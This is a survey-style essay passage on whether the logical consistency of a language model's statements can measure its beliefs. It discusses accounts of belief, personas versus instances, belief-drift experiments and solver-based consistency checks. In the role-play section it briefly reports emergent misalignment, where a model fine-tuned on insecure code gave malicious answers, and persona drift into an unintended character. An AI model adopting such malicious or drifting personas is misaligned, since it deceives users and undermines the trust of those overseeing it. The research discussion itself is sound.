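# Consistency of a language model's outputs as a measure of its beliefs

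## The proposal to measure belief by consistency

A large language model is a computer program that continues a text. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini use these models to answer questions on subjects such as history and medicine. Philosophers and computer scientists disagree about whether the models believe what they state. A belief is a state of taking something to be true that guides what a system says and does. Accounts of belief differ on what that state consists of, and whether a language model counts as having beliefs depends on the account.

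The disagreement matters in practice because to lie is to state what one does not believe, so anyone who wants to find out whether a chatbot lies first needs a way to tell what it believes. Smolin and Wilder (2026) point out in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* that people already use beliefs and desires to explain models' behaviour and to define harmful behaviours that depend on intent, without systematically testing whether these concepts apply. Shanahan (2022) warned in *Talking About Large Language Models* that words such as "knows" and "believes" make it easier to see these systems as more human than they are.

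One way to avoid the dispute is to examine a model's statements instead of its internals. A researcher collects many statements from one model, has a machine translate them into formal logic, and runs a program to check whether they can all be true together. This proposal, called the consistency proxy, uses the logical consistency of the collection as a measure of belief. It is appealing because two researchers who cannot agree on what a belief is can still agree that three sentences contradict each other. Whether the result bears on belief depends on where the statements come from and on what belief is.

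### How a language model produces statements

Most current chatbots use a design called the transformer, which Goldstein and Levinstein describe briefly in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*. The model receives text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and computes a probability for every token that could come next. After "The cat sat on the", it assigns some probability to each of "mat", "banana" and "aardvark". To compute these probabilities, it first turns each token into an embedding, a long list of numbers that initially carries information about that token alone. The embeddings then pass through many layers. In each layer, self-attention adds information from earlier tokens, so the embedding for "sat" may come to carry the information that a cat was the subject. A small neural network in the layer then refines the result. The model computes the probabilities from the last token's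 final embedding.

A list of probabilities is not yet a statement. To get one, the software around the model picks a token, usually at random in proportion to the probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This is sampling. For a context c and a response made up of tokens t₁ to tₙ, the probability of the whole response is a product:

p(response | c) = p(t₁ | c) × p(t₂ | c, t₁) × … × p(tₙ | c, t₁, …, tₙ₋₁)

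The same question can therefore yield different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary, and at temperature 0 the software always takes the most probable token. The wording of the question is part of c, so rewording it changes the probabilities too. A statement set, the assertions that a researcher tests for consistency, is thus a sample from a distribution, and two researchers who question the same model may get different sets.

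Developers train such a model in two main phases. In pre-training, they feed it the opening of an existing text, compare its probabilities with the words that actually follow, and adjust its parameters to improve its predictions. This rewards plausible continuations. A model gains from predicting "Paris" after "The Eiffel Tower is in the city of" because people write that, and it would gain equally from predicting a popular falsehood. Goldstein and Levinstein grant that pre-training puts no direct pressure on a model to represent the truth, but they argue that representing the world may be an efficient means to good prediction. Some grasp of physics, for example, helps to predict the next word of a physics textbook. In fine-tuning, people or other AI systems rate the model's responses, and developers train the model to produce the kinds of responses that get high ratings. This favours true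 responses to the extent that the raters recognise and prefer them. In this basic form, neither phase compares a model's statements in different conversations.

### Three accounts of belief

The blog post *scattered thoughts on what it means for an llm to believe* recounts a discussion about whether several systems believe that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris. The tower itself carries this information in a sense, but has no beliefs. The participants disagreed about a bare language model that can correctly complete the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Max Heitmann, a co-founder of the group Aether, held that a model that cannot act on the information cannot believe it, while the post's author thought that the correct completion already showed a belief of some kind. They also considered an agent, a language model with control of a laptop, that books travel and a hotel in Paris when a user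 asks it to book a trip to the Eiffel Tower. Everyone agreed that this agent believed the tower to be in Paris.

The split comes from different ideas of what a belief is. On the representational account, to believe that the tower is in Paris is to have an internal state that stands for that proposition and plays the right role in the system. The printed sentence is at most a sign of that belief. Philosophers disagree about what the role is. Goldstein and Levinstein consider several candidates, among them that the state carries information about the world, that it causes behaviour, and that it enters into recognisable patterns of reasoning. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria of their own in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (2024). To find the belief in a chatbot, a researcher would look for patterns of internal activity that reveal the tower's location, and show that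 altering those patterns alters the answers. *LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (2026) reports such findings, including reliable changes in behaviour after intervention on a model's activations. For the trip-booking agent, the researcher would check whether the same state affects the choice of destination. If an intervention changes the represented city to Rome, the agent should buy a ticket to Rome.

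The dispositional account puts belief in the pattern of what a system does and would do. Schwitzgebel, in *Superficialism About Belief, and How We Will Decide That Robots "Believe"*, compares beliefs to personality traits: to be an extravert is to act and react as extraverts do, whatever the brain behind it looks like. His own version of the account includes dispositions to conscious experience, such as surprise on learning that the thing is false, and on that version nobody can say whether a machine believes without first saying whether it is conscious. To allow useful talk in the meantime he introduces "belief*", pronounced with or without the asterisk, which leaves consciousness out. A language model has the belief* that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris if

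- it consistently gives that answer, or an equivalent one, to a direct question;
- it frequently produces the claim, or one like it, where the claim is relevant to something else it is writing;
- it rarely denies the claim or professes ignorance of it, and rarely denies what plainly follows from it and its other beliefs*;
- where the claim and its other beliefs* plainly imply something that matters to the text ahead, it commonly states that consequence or enters a state that makes it easier to state later;
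- these dispositions stay fairly stable unless contrary evidence turns up.

A chatbot can satisfy all of this in text. With an agent, we can also look at what it does. In Schwitzgebel's example, a nursing robot knows which drawer holds a patient's pills, but somebody moves them while it is away. When the pills are due, the robot goes to the old drawer, and it is natural to explain this by saying that it believes the pills are still there. If a trip-booking agent relied on an out-of-date address and sent its user to the wrong street, we would naturally explain its mistake the same way.

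Schwitzgebel judged that models generally fell short of belief*. In March 2025 he asked Claude 3.7 Sonnet which element is two places to the right of manganese in the periodic table. It answered iron, gave iron the atomic number 27, then listed cobalt as number 27 and concluded that the answer was cobalt. He found answers far more stable on common knowledge, such as the capital of France. Newer models have replaced the ones he questioned, so this error is weak evidence about current systems. His more important point is that a model can have belief* about some propositions and not others. It may have belief* about Paris while its answers about cobalt remain, in his word, "wobbly".

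According to interpretationism, which philosophers associate with Daniel Dennett and Donald Davidson, a system believes that the tower is in Paris if the best explanation of its behaviour attributes that belief to it, along with suitable desires. Together, the belief about the tower and a desire to carry out the user's request predict that the system will book a train to Paris, a hotel there, and a flight if the trains are on strike, but neither predicts much alone. A chatbot's single answer is weaker evidence, because many explanations fit it. Goldstein and Levinstein reply that a person who lived entirely through text could still have beliefs and desires, so text gives enough room for action. They are less sure that language models behave steadily enough, because an agent's goals come from its user's prompt, each session starts afresh, and small changes of wording can change behaviour considerably.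 Smolin and Wilder treat the question statistically, inferring a hidden belief from a model's outputs and measuring how well it predicts them. They conclude that highly capable models are "usefully described as holding beliefs".

Interpretationists, like pure behaviourists, hold that inner workings do not matter in themselves. On such views, Schwitzgebel's example of an entity made of solid balsa wood that always acts exactly as a believer would has beliefs. A defender of the representational account denies this. The accounts therefore give the consistency of a model's statements different roles. On the dispositional account, consistency is part of what it is to have the belief, as the conditions on denial and consequence show. For an interpretationist, it is part of what makes interpretation possible, since a speaker who both affirms and denies that the tower is in Paris gives an interpreter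 no basis for attributing either belief. On the representational account, consistency is an outward effect of belief that some other mechanism might also produce.

### Quasi-belief

Much work on language models can go ahead without settling which account is right, and the philosopher David Chalmers introduces the term "quasi-belief" for such work in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*. A system has a quasi-belief that *p* if its behaviour is interpretable, under an appropriate scheme, as that of something that believes *p*. An interpretationist would offer this definition as a theory of belief, but Chalmers only stipulates it as the meaning of a new term. He leaves open whether quasi-beliefs are beliefs, so the term sets aside the whole question of what belief is, and not just consciousness, as belief* does. He observes that most philosophers do not think interpretable behaviour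 is sufficient for belief.

A drawback of this definition is that even very simple systems can have quasi-beliefs. Chalmers himself calls them "cheap", since a Roomba robot vacuum cleaner quasi-believes that the flat has a certain layout if it carries a map. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, objects that the notion then covers ELIZA, a very simple early chatbot, as readily as a modern model, and so fails to mark the difference that people care about. Chalmers had already conceded that the term leaves this out. Congdon's better objection is that one instruction to play a villain can invert a model's quasi-beliefs. Something that flips so easily, he argues, looks more like a prediction of what fits the context than like a psychological state. This does not refute the definition, but it leaves unclear whose quasi-belief a given statement expresses, and a researcher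 who pools statements from many conversations has to address that question before testing anything.

### The premises of the consistency proxy

Laid out as an argument, the consistency proxy has four premises and a conclusion:

1. A believer's beliefs largely cohere.
2. A model's statements express what it would believe, if it believes anything.
3. A machine can translate those statements faithfully into formal logic.
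4. A solver can test whether the resulting formulas can all be true together.
5. So the measured consistency of a model's statements indicates that it has beliefs.

Coherence, in the opening premise, requires more than consistency. It includes giving the same answer when a question is reworded, accepting the plain consequences of what one has said and, for credences (degrees of belief between 0 and 1), obeying the laws of probability. Hase, Stengel-Eskin and colleagues (2024) ask whether such norms apply to language models, and propose to infer a model's credences from its next-token probabilities. Davidson went further than the premise needs and argued that a creature without a broadly coherent set of beliefs has no beliefs. The premise includes the word "largely" because people contradict themselves and still have beliefs.

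People present themselves as believing what they assert, but not what they only read aloud, so a statement does not always express a belief. The philosopher G. E. Moore drew attention to the link between assertion and belief with a puzzle about remarks like "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is". Such a remark can be true, since it can rain without the speaker knowing, but nobody can sensibly assert it. Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise this oddity. They built such sentences from 200 propositions, attributed them to a fictional speaker, Robin, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Like people, the models generally placed these sentences between ordinary coherent ones and flat contradictions. When Robin was only reading the first half off a worksheet, acceptance rose by an average of 53 percentage points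 for models that reasoned before answering and 40 for models that did not. In a further test, the situations in which the models thought Robin could say such a sentence did not match those in which they said they could say it themselves. Their written reasoning mostly applied a rule about the paradox that they had learned. Zheng and colleagues interpret these results as showing that the models know the paradox as a fact about sentences and not as a requirement on speakers.

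That result removes one easy argument for the premise, that a system which understands the norms of assertion must be following them. It does not show that a chatbot's own statements fail to be assertions, because the questions were about someone else's statements. When a model writes dialogue for a character or completes a user's sentence, it is closer to Robin with her worksheet than to Robin giving her opinion.

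Autoformalisation is the automatic translation of ordinary language into a formal language that a program can check. It has become much more practical because language models do this translation well. *Towards Autoformalization of LLM-generated Outputs for Requirement Verification* (2025) applies it to the outputs of language models and reports promise for checking their logical consistency, though it describes its findings as limited. Formalisation errors can introduce contradictions that are absent from the original output or hide real ones.

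A solver is a program that tries to determine whether a set of formulas can all be true together. If φ(s) is the formula for a statement s, a statement set {s₁, …, sₙ} is consistent when some possible state of affairs makes

φ(s₁) ∧ φ(s₂) ∧ … ∧ φ(sₙ)

true, where ∧ means "and". Suppose a model states that the Eiffel Tower is in Paris, that Paris is in France, and that the Eiffel Tower is not in France. Any reader sees the conflict. A solver that receives the formulas In(tower, Paris), In(Paris, France) and ¬In(tower, France), where ¬ means "not", finds none. "In" is for the solver an arbitrary relation, and nothing stops it from holding in the first two cases and failing in the third. Only when someone adds the rule that a thing inside a place is also inside whatever contains that place does the set become contradictory. The verdict thus depends on the background rules as well as on the model's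 words.

A solver would also classify Moore's sentence, "It is raining and I do not believe that it is raining," as consistent. The sentence has the form p ∧ ¬B(p), where B(p) means that the speaker believes p, and both halves can be true at once. A model that attached such a disclaimer to each of its statements could have a perfectly consistent set of statements, but few people would consider it a good example of a believer.

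### Three strengths of the conclusion

Even if believers are mostly consistent and a certain model is consistent, that doesn't prove the model is a believer, just as a dog's ability to swim doesn't prove it is a fish. How much the argument establishes depends on how strongly we read the word "indicates".

The strongest version of the proposal defines belief as consistency, so that having beliefs is nothing more than producing statements that pass the test. The inference from consistency to belief is then trivially valid, but the definition is implausible. It implies that a railway timetable without mistakes has beliefs about trains, and that a person who holds two incompatible opinions on a matter has no beliefs about it. Even belief*, which requires neither consciousness nor any particular inner structure, involves stability, relevance and the use of a claim in further inference, and a solver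 checks none of these.

The evidential version is more moderate. Here consistency raises the probability that a model has beliefs, by an amount that depends on how likely the same result would be without them. In the notation of probability theory, with B for "the model has beliefs" and C for "its statements pass the test",

odds of B given C = prior odds of B × p(C | B) / p(C | not B).

Suppose a system with beliefs would pass a consistency test nine times in ten. A pass then triples the odds that a system has beliefs if one without them would pass three times in ten, but multiplies those odds by only 1.125 if it would pass eight times in ten. The opening premise concerns only the pass rate of systems with beliefs, while the argument over the evidential version is mostly about the pass rate of systems without them. For questions about the Eiffel Tower, that second rate is probably high,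 because the texts from which models learn almost all agree on where it stands, and a system that merely reproduced common phrasings would be consistent about it too. Consistency would be stronger evidence of belief on questions that those texts do not answer, or answer in conflicting ways.

The third possibility is that, if nobody can establish whether a language model "really" believes anything, researchers might stop asking and report consistency instead, much as Chalmers gives up belief for quasi-belief. Nothing can refute such a replacement, though it can turn out to be useless. People want to know what a system believes because they want to know what it will say and do, so a consistency score is useful only if it helps with that. Someone who adopts the score on these terms cannot then conclude that a model with a high score has lied, since lying depends on the notion of belief that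 the score was meant to replace.

### An early version

Logical tests of this kind predate the current models. Betz and Richardson (2023), in *Probabilistic coherence, logical consistency, and Bayesian learning*, trained language models on synthetic texts and argued that suitably trained models hold logically consistent degrees of belief and can revise them in light of new evidence. *Evaluating Language Model Character Traits* (Ward, Yang and colleagues, 2024) is the nearest precedent for the consistency proxy, because it questioned general-purpose models without training them further. Ward, Yang and colleagues aimed to describe models in everyday psychological terms without making assumptions about their internal workings. They defined a character trait as a score computed from a model's inputs and outputs, and treated coherent belief as one such trait. They counted a model as believing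 something if it answered "Yes" when asked about it, a criterion they took from a formulation of Schwitzgebel's that resembles the direct-question condition for belief*.

Ward and colleagues used Leap-of-Thought, a data set of linked propositions. One item consists of "birds have wings" (A), "a blackbird is a bird" (the link, A → B) and "blackbirds have wings" (B). A model that answered "Yes" to both A and the link scored 1 for the item if it also answered "Yes" to B, and 0 if it answered "No". They excluded items on which the model did not accept both A and the link, since it was then not committed to B. The coherence score was the percentage of the remaining items on which the model scored 1. They set the temperature to 0, took one answer to each question, and repeated the calculation on different samples of questions to see how much the score varied.

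Ward and colleagues ran the test on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Mistral and found no clear overall trend. Larger models tended to do somewhat better within the Claude and Mistral families, but Claude-instant-1.2 was an exception, with the highest accuracy and coherence of all the models tested. Fine-tuning to follow instructions made no visible difference to the Mistral models. Ward and colleagues concluded that language models can exhibit coherent beliefs on the questions in the test. They warned that question-answering is a narrow way to assess beliefs, that multiple-choice answers limit what a model can express, and that the result might not carry over to other settings. The developers have since replaced all of these models, so the scores are of historical interest, but the method can still be used.

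This is a reduced version of the consistency proxy. The data set supplies the logical link, so no machine has to formalise anything, and the score can register only one contradiction, the triple {A, A → B, ¬B}. A program that answered "Yes" to every question would get full marks for coherence, and only the separate accuracy score might reveal the problem. A model that has simply learned that blackbirds have wings also answers correctly without drawing on the other two propositions. In *Assessing the Belief Consistency of Large Language Models*, Tsujimura, Rikters and colleagues criticise all tests that rely on questions with known answers, because skill at the task obscures the consistency that the test is supposed to measure.

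## Whose statements are being compared

A contradiction makes a believer inconsistent only if that believer holds both sides of it. If one historian says an explorer reached the North Pole and another says he never did, neither is inconsistent. A researcher testing a chatbot therefore has to decide whose statements go into the statement set before running a solver on it. This decision is trivial for a person, but a language model takes part in many separate conversations at once, and it may answer as a helpful assistant in one and as a pirate in another.

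### Weights, instances and personas

A model's weights are the numbers set by training, and every conversation with the model uses the same ones. An instance is the weights together with the text of one conversation. That text grows with every message, so an instance can contain information that the weights lack. A persona is a character or role that a model takes on in its text. The most familiar is the assistant that answers users in a chatbot. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that models learn to simulate many characters in pre-training, and that later training brings out and refines the assistant.

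Suppose a researcher collects six answers from one model about journeys over the ice to the North Pole. Frederick Cook claimed to have reached it in 1908 and Robert Peary in 1909, and historians have doubted both claims. In conversation A, a user asks about Peary's navigation and the model supports his claim. In conversation B, the user has pasted an article that attacks Peary's account. In conversation C, the user asks the model to play Cook.

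| | Source | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Conversation A | Peary reached the Pole in 1909. |
| 2 | Conversation A | Nobody reached it before 1909. |
| 3 | Conversation B | Peary never reached the Pole. |
| 4 | Conversation B | Nobody reached it before 1968. |
| 5 | Role-play | I reached the Pole in 1908. |
| 6 | Role-play | Peary reached it in 1909, a year after me. |

Within each conversation the two answers can be true together, so all three instances are consistent. If the weights are the believer, all six answers go into one set. Answer 3 then conflicts with 1 and 6, answer 4 with 1, 5 and 6, and answer 2 with 5 and 6. At most three of the six can be true together. If the answers are grouped by persona, the assistant, which gave answers 1 to 4, contradicts itself, while Cook is consistent. The choice also affects the translation into logic, because "I" in answer 5 means Cook if the statement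 belongs to the character and the model if it does not.

### Models, hardware and conversations

Chalmers (2025) discusses this choice as a question about what a user is talking to. *Where is the Mind?* (Beckmann and Butlin, 2026) lists his criteria. The thing the user talks to should actually process the inputs and produce the outputs, last through the conversation, have coherent apparent beliefs and desires, and form a single system. The quasi-beliefs a theory attributes to it should also be the ones it appears to have.

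Chalmers rejects the model itself, the abstract function that the weights define, as a candidate. It need not be running anywhere, it does not change during a conversation, and it behaves so differently in different contexts that no coherent description fits it. Only the last reason matters for a consistency test, and the six answers show why. Hardware is also a poor candidate, because a service may process one message in New York, the next in Texas and the third in California, and a single chip can work on many conversations at once. A set of statements from one chip would contain fragments of many conversations and perhaps no complete one.

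This leaves the instance. But some services switch between models in the middle of a conversation, for example from a standard model to one that reasons at length, and Chalmers wants the user's interlocutor to remain the same after the switch. He therefore identifies the interlocutor with a thread, a sequence of instances in which each takes over the text of the conversation from the one before. In his summary, we talk to virtual entities bound to "conversation-based memory threads".

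Beckmann and Butlin object that too much is lost when a conversation switches models. As a model processes each token, it stores lists of numbers that self-attention uses when processing later tokens. These numbers can carry information that is not yet in the text. In an experiment that Beckmann and Butlin report, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) asked Claude for a line to rhyme with "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Activity representing "rabbit" appeared before Claude wrote the first word of its line, which ended with "starving rabbit". If another model had taken over after the words "His hunger", it could not have used Claude's stored numbers, which are usable only with the weights that produced them, and it might have ended the line with "habit". Beckmann and Butlin conclude that such a conversation contains two minds in succession, if it contains any, so they prefer the instance to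 the thread. A researcher who accepts their argument has to record which model wrote each statement, even within one conversation.

The philosopher Jonathan Birch (2025) rejects both instances and threads. He argues that only the transcript and the similarity of the weights connect one step of generation with the next, which he thinks is far too little to make a lasting subject. He calls the apparent partner in conversation a "persisting interlocutor illusion". Beckmann and Butlin reply that self-attention carries a large amount of information forward. When Llama 3 70B, now a small model, predicts the token after the first hundred, it draws on 64,000 links to earlier positions (8 heads × 80 layers × 100 positions), and each link carries 128 numbers.

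The amount of data passed from one token to the next does not settle the dispute, because Birch could reply that the transcript and the weights already determine what the stores contain. Beckmann and Butlin themselves say that the same model can rebuild almost identical stores from the transcript, and services routinely do this when a conversation moves to another server. If Birch is right that nothing psychological lasts from one token to the next, then no believer lasts through the conversation whose statements could conflict, and the consistency proxy has nothing to measure.

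### Choosing the believer by its coherence

In *What Does ChatGPT Want?*, Goldstein and Lederman (2025) take an interpretationist approach, looking for the entity whose behaviour we can predict by attributing a fairly simple and coherent set of beliefs and desires to it. Like Chalmers, they find the model as a whole too erratic, so they attribute beliefs and desires to instances. They propose that an instance wants to be helpful, honest and harmless, and that its prompt may give it further goals. This accounts for the role-play about Cook quite well, since the instance is helping a user who asked for a performance, and answers 5 and 6 need not express any beliefs.

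However, this method creates a difficulty for the consistency proxy, because if a researcher picks the believer by looking for coherence and then measures how coherent it is, part of the result comes from the picking. In the extreme case, each of the six answers could be assigned its own believer, and all six believers would count as consistent. Goldstein and Lederman guard against this by requiring that we not divide the system too finely, but how finely we may divide it remains a matter of judgement. Chalmers's criteria raise the same problem, since coherence is one of them. The remedy is to decide which statements belong to one believer before looking at the answers and on grounds other than coherence, for instance by treating each conversation as one set of statements.

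Beckmann and Butlin's main objection to Goldstein and Lederman is that an instance can change character without being instructed to. Chalmers regularly receives emails from people who say that a conscious being has emerged in their long conversations with a chatbot, and he calls this character Aura. Aura's apparent beliefs and desires differ from the assistant's, and no one would expect them from the three default desires or the goals in the prompt. A single instance may therefore need incompatible descriptions for its first and second hours.

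### Role-play

Shanahan and others draw a more radical conclusion from such changes. In the account he and his colleagues gave in 2023, a model is a simulator that can play any number of characters, and what it writes belongs to whichever character it is playing. On this view, neither the model nor a character holds beliefs, because the model is too unlike an agent and the characters are too short-lived. Answers 1 to 4 are then as much a performance as Cook's boast, and a consistency test measures how well the model stays in character. Beckmann and Butlin report that Shanahan has also suggested that "I" in a model's text may refer to different things in different contexts. *Palatable Conceptions of Disembodied Being* (2025) extends this line of thought to the question of which conception of consciousness, if any, could fit agents without bodies.

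The main objection is that some characters persist. Developers work hard to make the assistant stable. Another persona appeared by accident when researchers fine-tuned a model to write insecure code and it began to give malicious answers on unrelated subjects, a result known as emergent misalignment. Lu and colleagues (2026) had three models play 275 roles, averaged the internal activity for each role, and looked for the directions in which the averages differed most. In Gemma 2 27B, four directions accounted for 70% of the variation. In all three models, the direction of greatest variation ran from roles like teacher and librarian to roles like ghost and demon.

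Beckmann and Butlin ran a small experiment on Qwen 3 32B. They took a conversation in which the model had drifted into the character Aura and altered the stored activity for its own earlier messages, moving it towards the assistant without changing the text. They then asked "who are you?" ten times. The unaltered model called itself a "ghost in the machine" every time, and the altered one called itself a language model every time. They describe the result as preliminary, and it concerns a single model, but it is hard to reconcile with the idea that the character exists only in the text.

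They therefore add two candidates. A believer might be a persona within one conversation, or the machinery that produces a given persona in every conversation with the same model. In the North Pole example, the assistant in conversation A is consistent under the first option, but under the second it shares a mind with the assistant in conversation B and contradicts itself.

The strongest argument against both comes from memory. Phineas Gage, a railway worker, became a different character after an iron rod went through his brain, but we count him as the same man, and he kept his memories. A persona that appears halfway through a conversation likewise has access to everything before it, so if it were a separate speaker, it would begin with someone else's memories. The persona view also implies that Aura can deny what the assistant said twenty messages earlier without contradiction, so a model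 that users can persuade to abandon any claim might get a perfect score.

Some roles are too shallow to be candidates. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (2026) describes a test in which researchers ask a model that has made a false claim a follow-up question whose answer should depend on whether it believes the claim. A grader then sorts the replies into those that fit the claim, contradict it, hedge, or are incoherent. Beckmann and Butlin report evidence that convincing historical roles, such as Charles Darwin, leave a model's internal representations of truth largely intact, whereas emergent misalignment changes them more broadly. They therefore treat roles like Darwin as a thin layer on top of a persona. On that evidence, Cook's two answers should stay out of the assistant's statement set. It is less clear whether Cook could have a set of his own. Keeling and Street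 (2026), in *Chuck, Wilson and the emergence of artificial minds in human-AI conversations*, argue against Birch's claim that such characters exist only in the user's mind.

### How much instances differ

These arguments don't settle how much two instances of one model disagree. If they almost always agreed, it would matter little whether we assign beliefs to the weights or to the instance. Smolin and Wilder measured the disagreement directly in a follow-up to their main experiment on predicting a model's choices from an inferred belief.

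They tested Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, both at temperature 1, on 30 cases from each of three fields. The models had to judge how likely it was that a patient had chronic kidney disease, that a certain player in a game of Werewolf was a werewolf, or that one version of a survey experiment would produce a higher average than another. For each case, they had the model reason about the question five times, without asking it for a number. Each of these five texts, or prefixes, was the start of a separate instance. They then sampled five independent probability estimates from each prefix, for a total of 750 per model and field.

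If the line of reasoning made no difference, answers from the same prefix would be no closer to each other than answers from different prefixes. Smolin and Wilder calculated the intraclass correlation,

ICC = variance between prefixes / (variance between prefixes + variance within prefixes),

which is 0 if the prefix makes no difference and 1 if it determines the answer completely. It was typically around 0.5. About half of the variance in the stated probabilities for a single case thus came from the reasoning that the instance happened to have produced. The evidence about the patient or the game was identical every time, and so were the weights.

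In a second version, they sampled 20 prefixes per case and put 16 different prompts to each, three about probabilities and 13 about decisions. They then used the answers to one kind of prompt to predict the answers to the other. Predictions were generally better, sometimes substantially, when both sets of answers came from the same prefix, but answers from a different prefix for the same case usually had some predictive value.

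Instances of one model therefore resemble people who had the same education and read the same file, but thought about it separately. They tend to agree, and when two disagree, neither has contradicted itself. Someone who insists that the weights are the believer can treat the differences as noise around a shared opinion, but that noise then includes whole lines of argument. The ICC describes only variation within a case, so it does not show that half of what a model believes depends on the instance. The other half of that variation arose among answers with the same prefix, perhaps because the request for a probability also told the model to give its reasoning first, which allowed the five answers to diverge again. Smolin and Wilder tested two models well below the strongest of 2026, and a more capable model might more often reach the same conclusion through different reasoning.

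A consistency test can account for this by reporting two scores, one for statements from the same conversation and one for statements from different conversations with the same evidence. If only the second score were low, that would mean the model's opinion depends on the course its reasoning happens to take in each conversation.

### Keeping a belief through one conversation

Even a single instance can change its answer for good reasons. If the user in conversation A pastes in the article against Peary and the model then says that he never reached the Pole, this conflicts with its earlier answer because it has responded to new evidence. A statement set for an instance should therefore contain only what it would assert at one point in the conversation, and a test of persistence must exclude new evidence that would justify a change.

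Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, used a guessing game. They gave a model ten numbers between 0 and 99, told it to choose one secretly and keep to it, and had a second model ask yes-or-no questions. In another version, the model chose among ten entities of various kinds. After each turn, the researchers asked the model which item it had chosen, but did so in a copy of the conversation so that the question and its answer never entered the main one. The drift rate is the share of turns at which the reported choice changed. A third model checked the answers in the main conversation for contradictions.

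A model can do badly on one measure and well on the other. If it switches its chosen animal from a polar bear to a panda, and every answer so far is true of both, the guesser won't notice the change. The results, in per cent, were as follows.

| Model | Numbers: drift | Numbers: contradictions | Entities: drift | Entities: contradictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 43 | 0 | 23 | 0 |
| Seed-1.6 | 17 | 43 | 11 | 0 |
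| Seed-1.6, reasoning | 29 | 0 | 11 | 5 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1 | 38 | 81 | 38 | 41 |
| DeepSeek-v3.1, reasoning | 54 | 29 | 27 | 7 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 100 | 0 | 12 | 3 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reasoning | 71 | 0 | 33 | 2 |

For most of the models, the reported choice changed at least once in every game. When the choice was a number, reasoning made Seed-1.6 and DeepSeek-v3.1 contradict themselves much less often, but their choices drifted more. Luo and colleagues suspect that reasoning overcomplicates a simple task, but it made DeepSeek's choice of entity and Claude's choice of number steadier. The percentages seem to be based on a few dozen games at most, so small differences mean little. All of these models have since been superseded.

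Luo and colleagues describe the drift as a change in the model's internal belief. They measured that belief by asking the model rather than by reading its activations, and the question may have prompted the model to pick something on the spot. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reported a different number after every turn but never contradicted itself in the main conversation. The simplest explanation is that it had not chosen a number and gave answers that left several candidates open. On the role-play view, we would expect this from a model playing someone with a secret. Each side branch is also a separate instance that shares the main conversation's history but ends with a different question. The conflict is therefore between two closely related instances rather than within one, although the instruction to keep the choice applied to both.

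Luo and colleagues then fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct on games without contradictions. One version penalised the model for departing from the distribution over the ten numbers that it had given at the first side question. This reduced drift from 37% to 14%, but the model still contradicted itself in every game. Another version trained the model with the standard loss on its replies to the side questions. This reduced the share of games with contradictions from 100% to 14%, but drift only fell to 32%. The first version therefore mostly steadied the hidden choice, while the second mostly made the visible answers more consistent. *Illusions of Confidence?* (2026) describes a related method that trains a model to give the same distribution of answers in many contexts.

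Tsujimura and colleagues tested whether a model's beliefs stay consistent as its context grows, with the aim of reading the model's text as a record of its reasoning. To keep skill from affecting the results, they wrote multiple-choice questions on which every option is correct. In an invented example, a model has to pick an even number from 2, 4, 6 and 8. Any choice is correct, so if the model picks 4 and later proceeds as though it had picked 6, better arithmetic would not have prevented the inconsistency. The design also separates such inconsistency from reasoning failures and biases.

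Tsujimura and colleagues found that size alone did not make models more consistent. Further pre-training on code and mathematics made models' beliefs more consistent, but models with this training also committed more logical failures. They conclude that consistency of belief and superficial consistency do not necessarily go together. A solver that receives only the finished statements would detect the additional failures but not the improvement.

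## Turning statements into formulas and checking them

After deciding which statements belong to one believer, a researcher must translate them from English into formulas before a solver can check them. Salla, Amancherla and Saravanan (2026), in *Quantifying Cross-Query Contradictions in Multi-Query LLM Reasoning*, automated most of this translation. They wrote 390 case files, each with a set of premises about a subject such as scheduling or access control and five to eight related questions. For each question, the model had to say whether the premises entail a given statement, contradict it or leave it open. A solver then tested whether the premises and all the answers could be true together.

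### The procedure

For a chatbot's general statements, where no case file supplies the premises, the procedure has seven steps.

1. Elicit answers from the model.
2. Split the answers into single claims. "The Eiffel Tower, which opened in 1889, is in Paris" makes two.
3. Fix the names and predicates. "The Eiffel Tower", "the tower" and "it" should all become one name. If one thing gets two names, contradictions about it disappear, and if two things share a name, false contradictions appear.
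4. Translate each claim into a formula that uses only this vocabulary.
5. Add background axioms, which spell out what speakers take for granted.
6. Run a solver on the statements and axioms together.
7. If the solver finds a contradiction, read the smallest conflicting subset and compare it with the original sentences.

Turning statements into formulas affects the consistency score. In Salla and colleagues' test, the answer "unknown" commits the model to nothing, so a model that always gave it could never contradict itself. Researchers therefore have to report how often a model abstained as well as how often it was consistent.

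Many solvers can return an unsatisfiable core, a subset of the formulas that is contradictory on its own. To shrink a core, a program removes one formula at a time and runs the solver again. If the remaining formulas still contradict each other, the program leaves the removed formula out. Otherwise, it puts the formula back. The resulting core is minimal, meaning that removing any one formula would make the rest consistent. A set of statements can contain several minimal cores of different sizes, so finding the smallest takes further work.

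In Salla and colleagues' main comparison, the answers were jointly consistent for 56% of the question sets, and for 94% after a repair step that used these cores. Their case files include the relevant rules, but most of the difficulties below arise when such rules are unstated.

### Birds and penguins

Suppose that a model states that birds fly, that penguins are birds and that penguins do not fly. A translator who writes these as universal rules gets

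∀x (Bird(x) → Flies(x))
∀x (Penguin(x) → Bird(x))
∀x (Penguin(x) → ¬Flies(x))

where ∀x means "for every x" and → means "if … then". A solver classifies the three formulas as consistent, but for a strange reason. If there were a penguin, the second rule would make it a bird, the first would make it fly, and the third would make it not fly. The rules can therefore all be true only if no penguin exists.

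The model then outputs "Percy is a penguin," which becomes Penguin(Percy). The solver finds a contradiction, and the minimal core consists of all four formulas, since dropping any one of them makes the others consistent. English speakers wouldn't normally hear a contradiction in the four sentences. "Birds fly" is a generic, which describes what birds are typically like and allows exceptions that the formula rules out.

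The translator can allow for exceptions by writing the first sentence as

∀x (Bird(x) ∧ ¬Exceptional(x) → Flies(x)).

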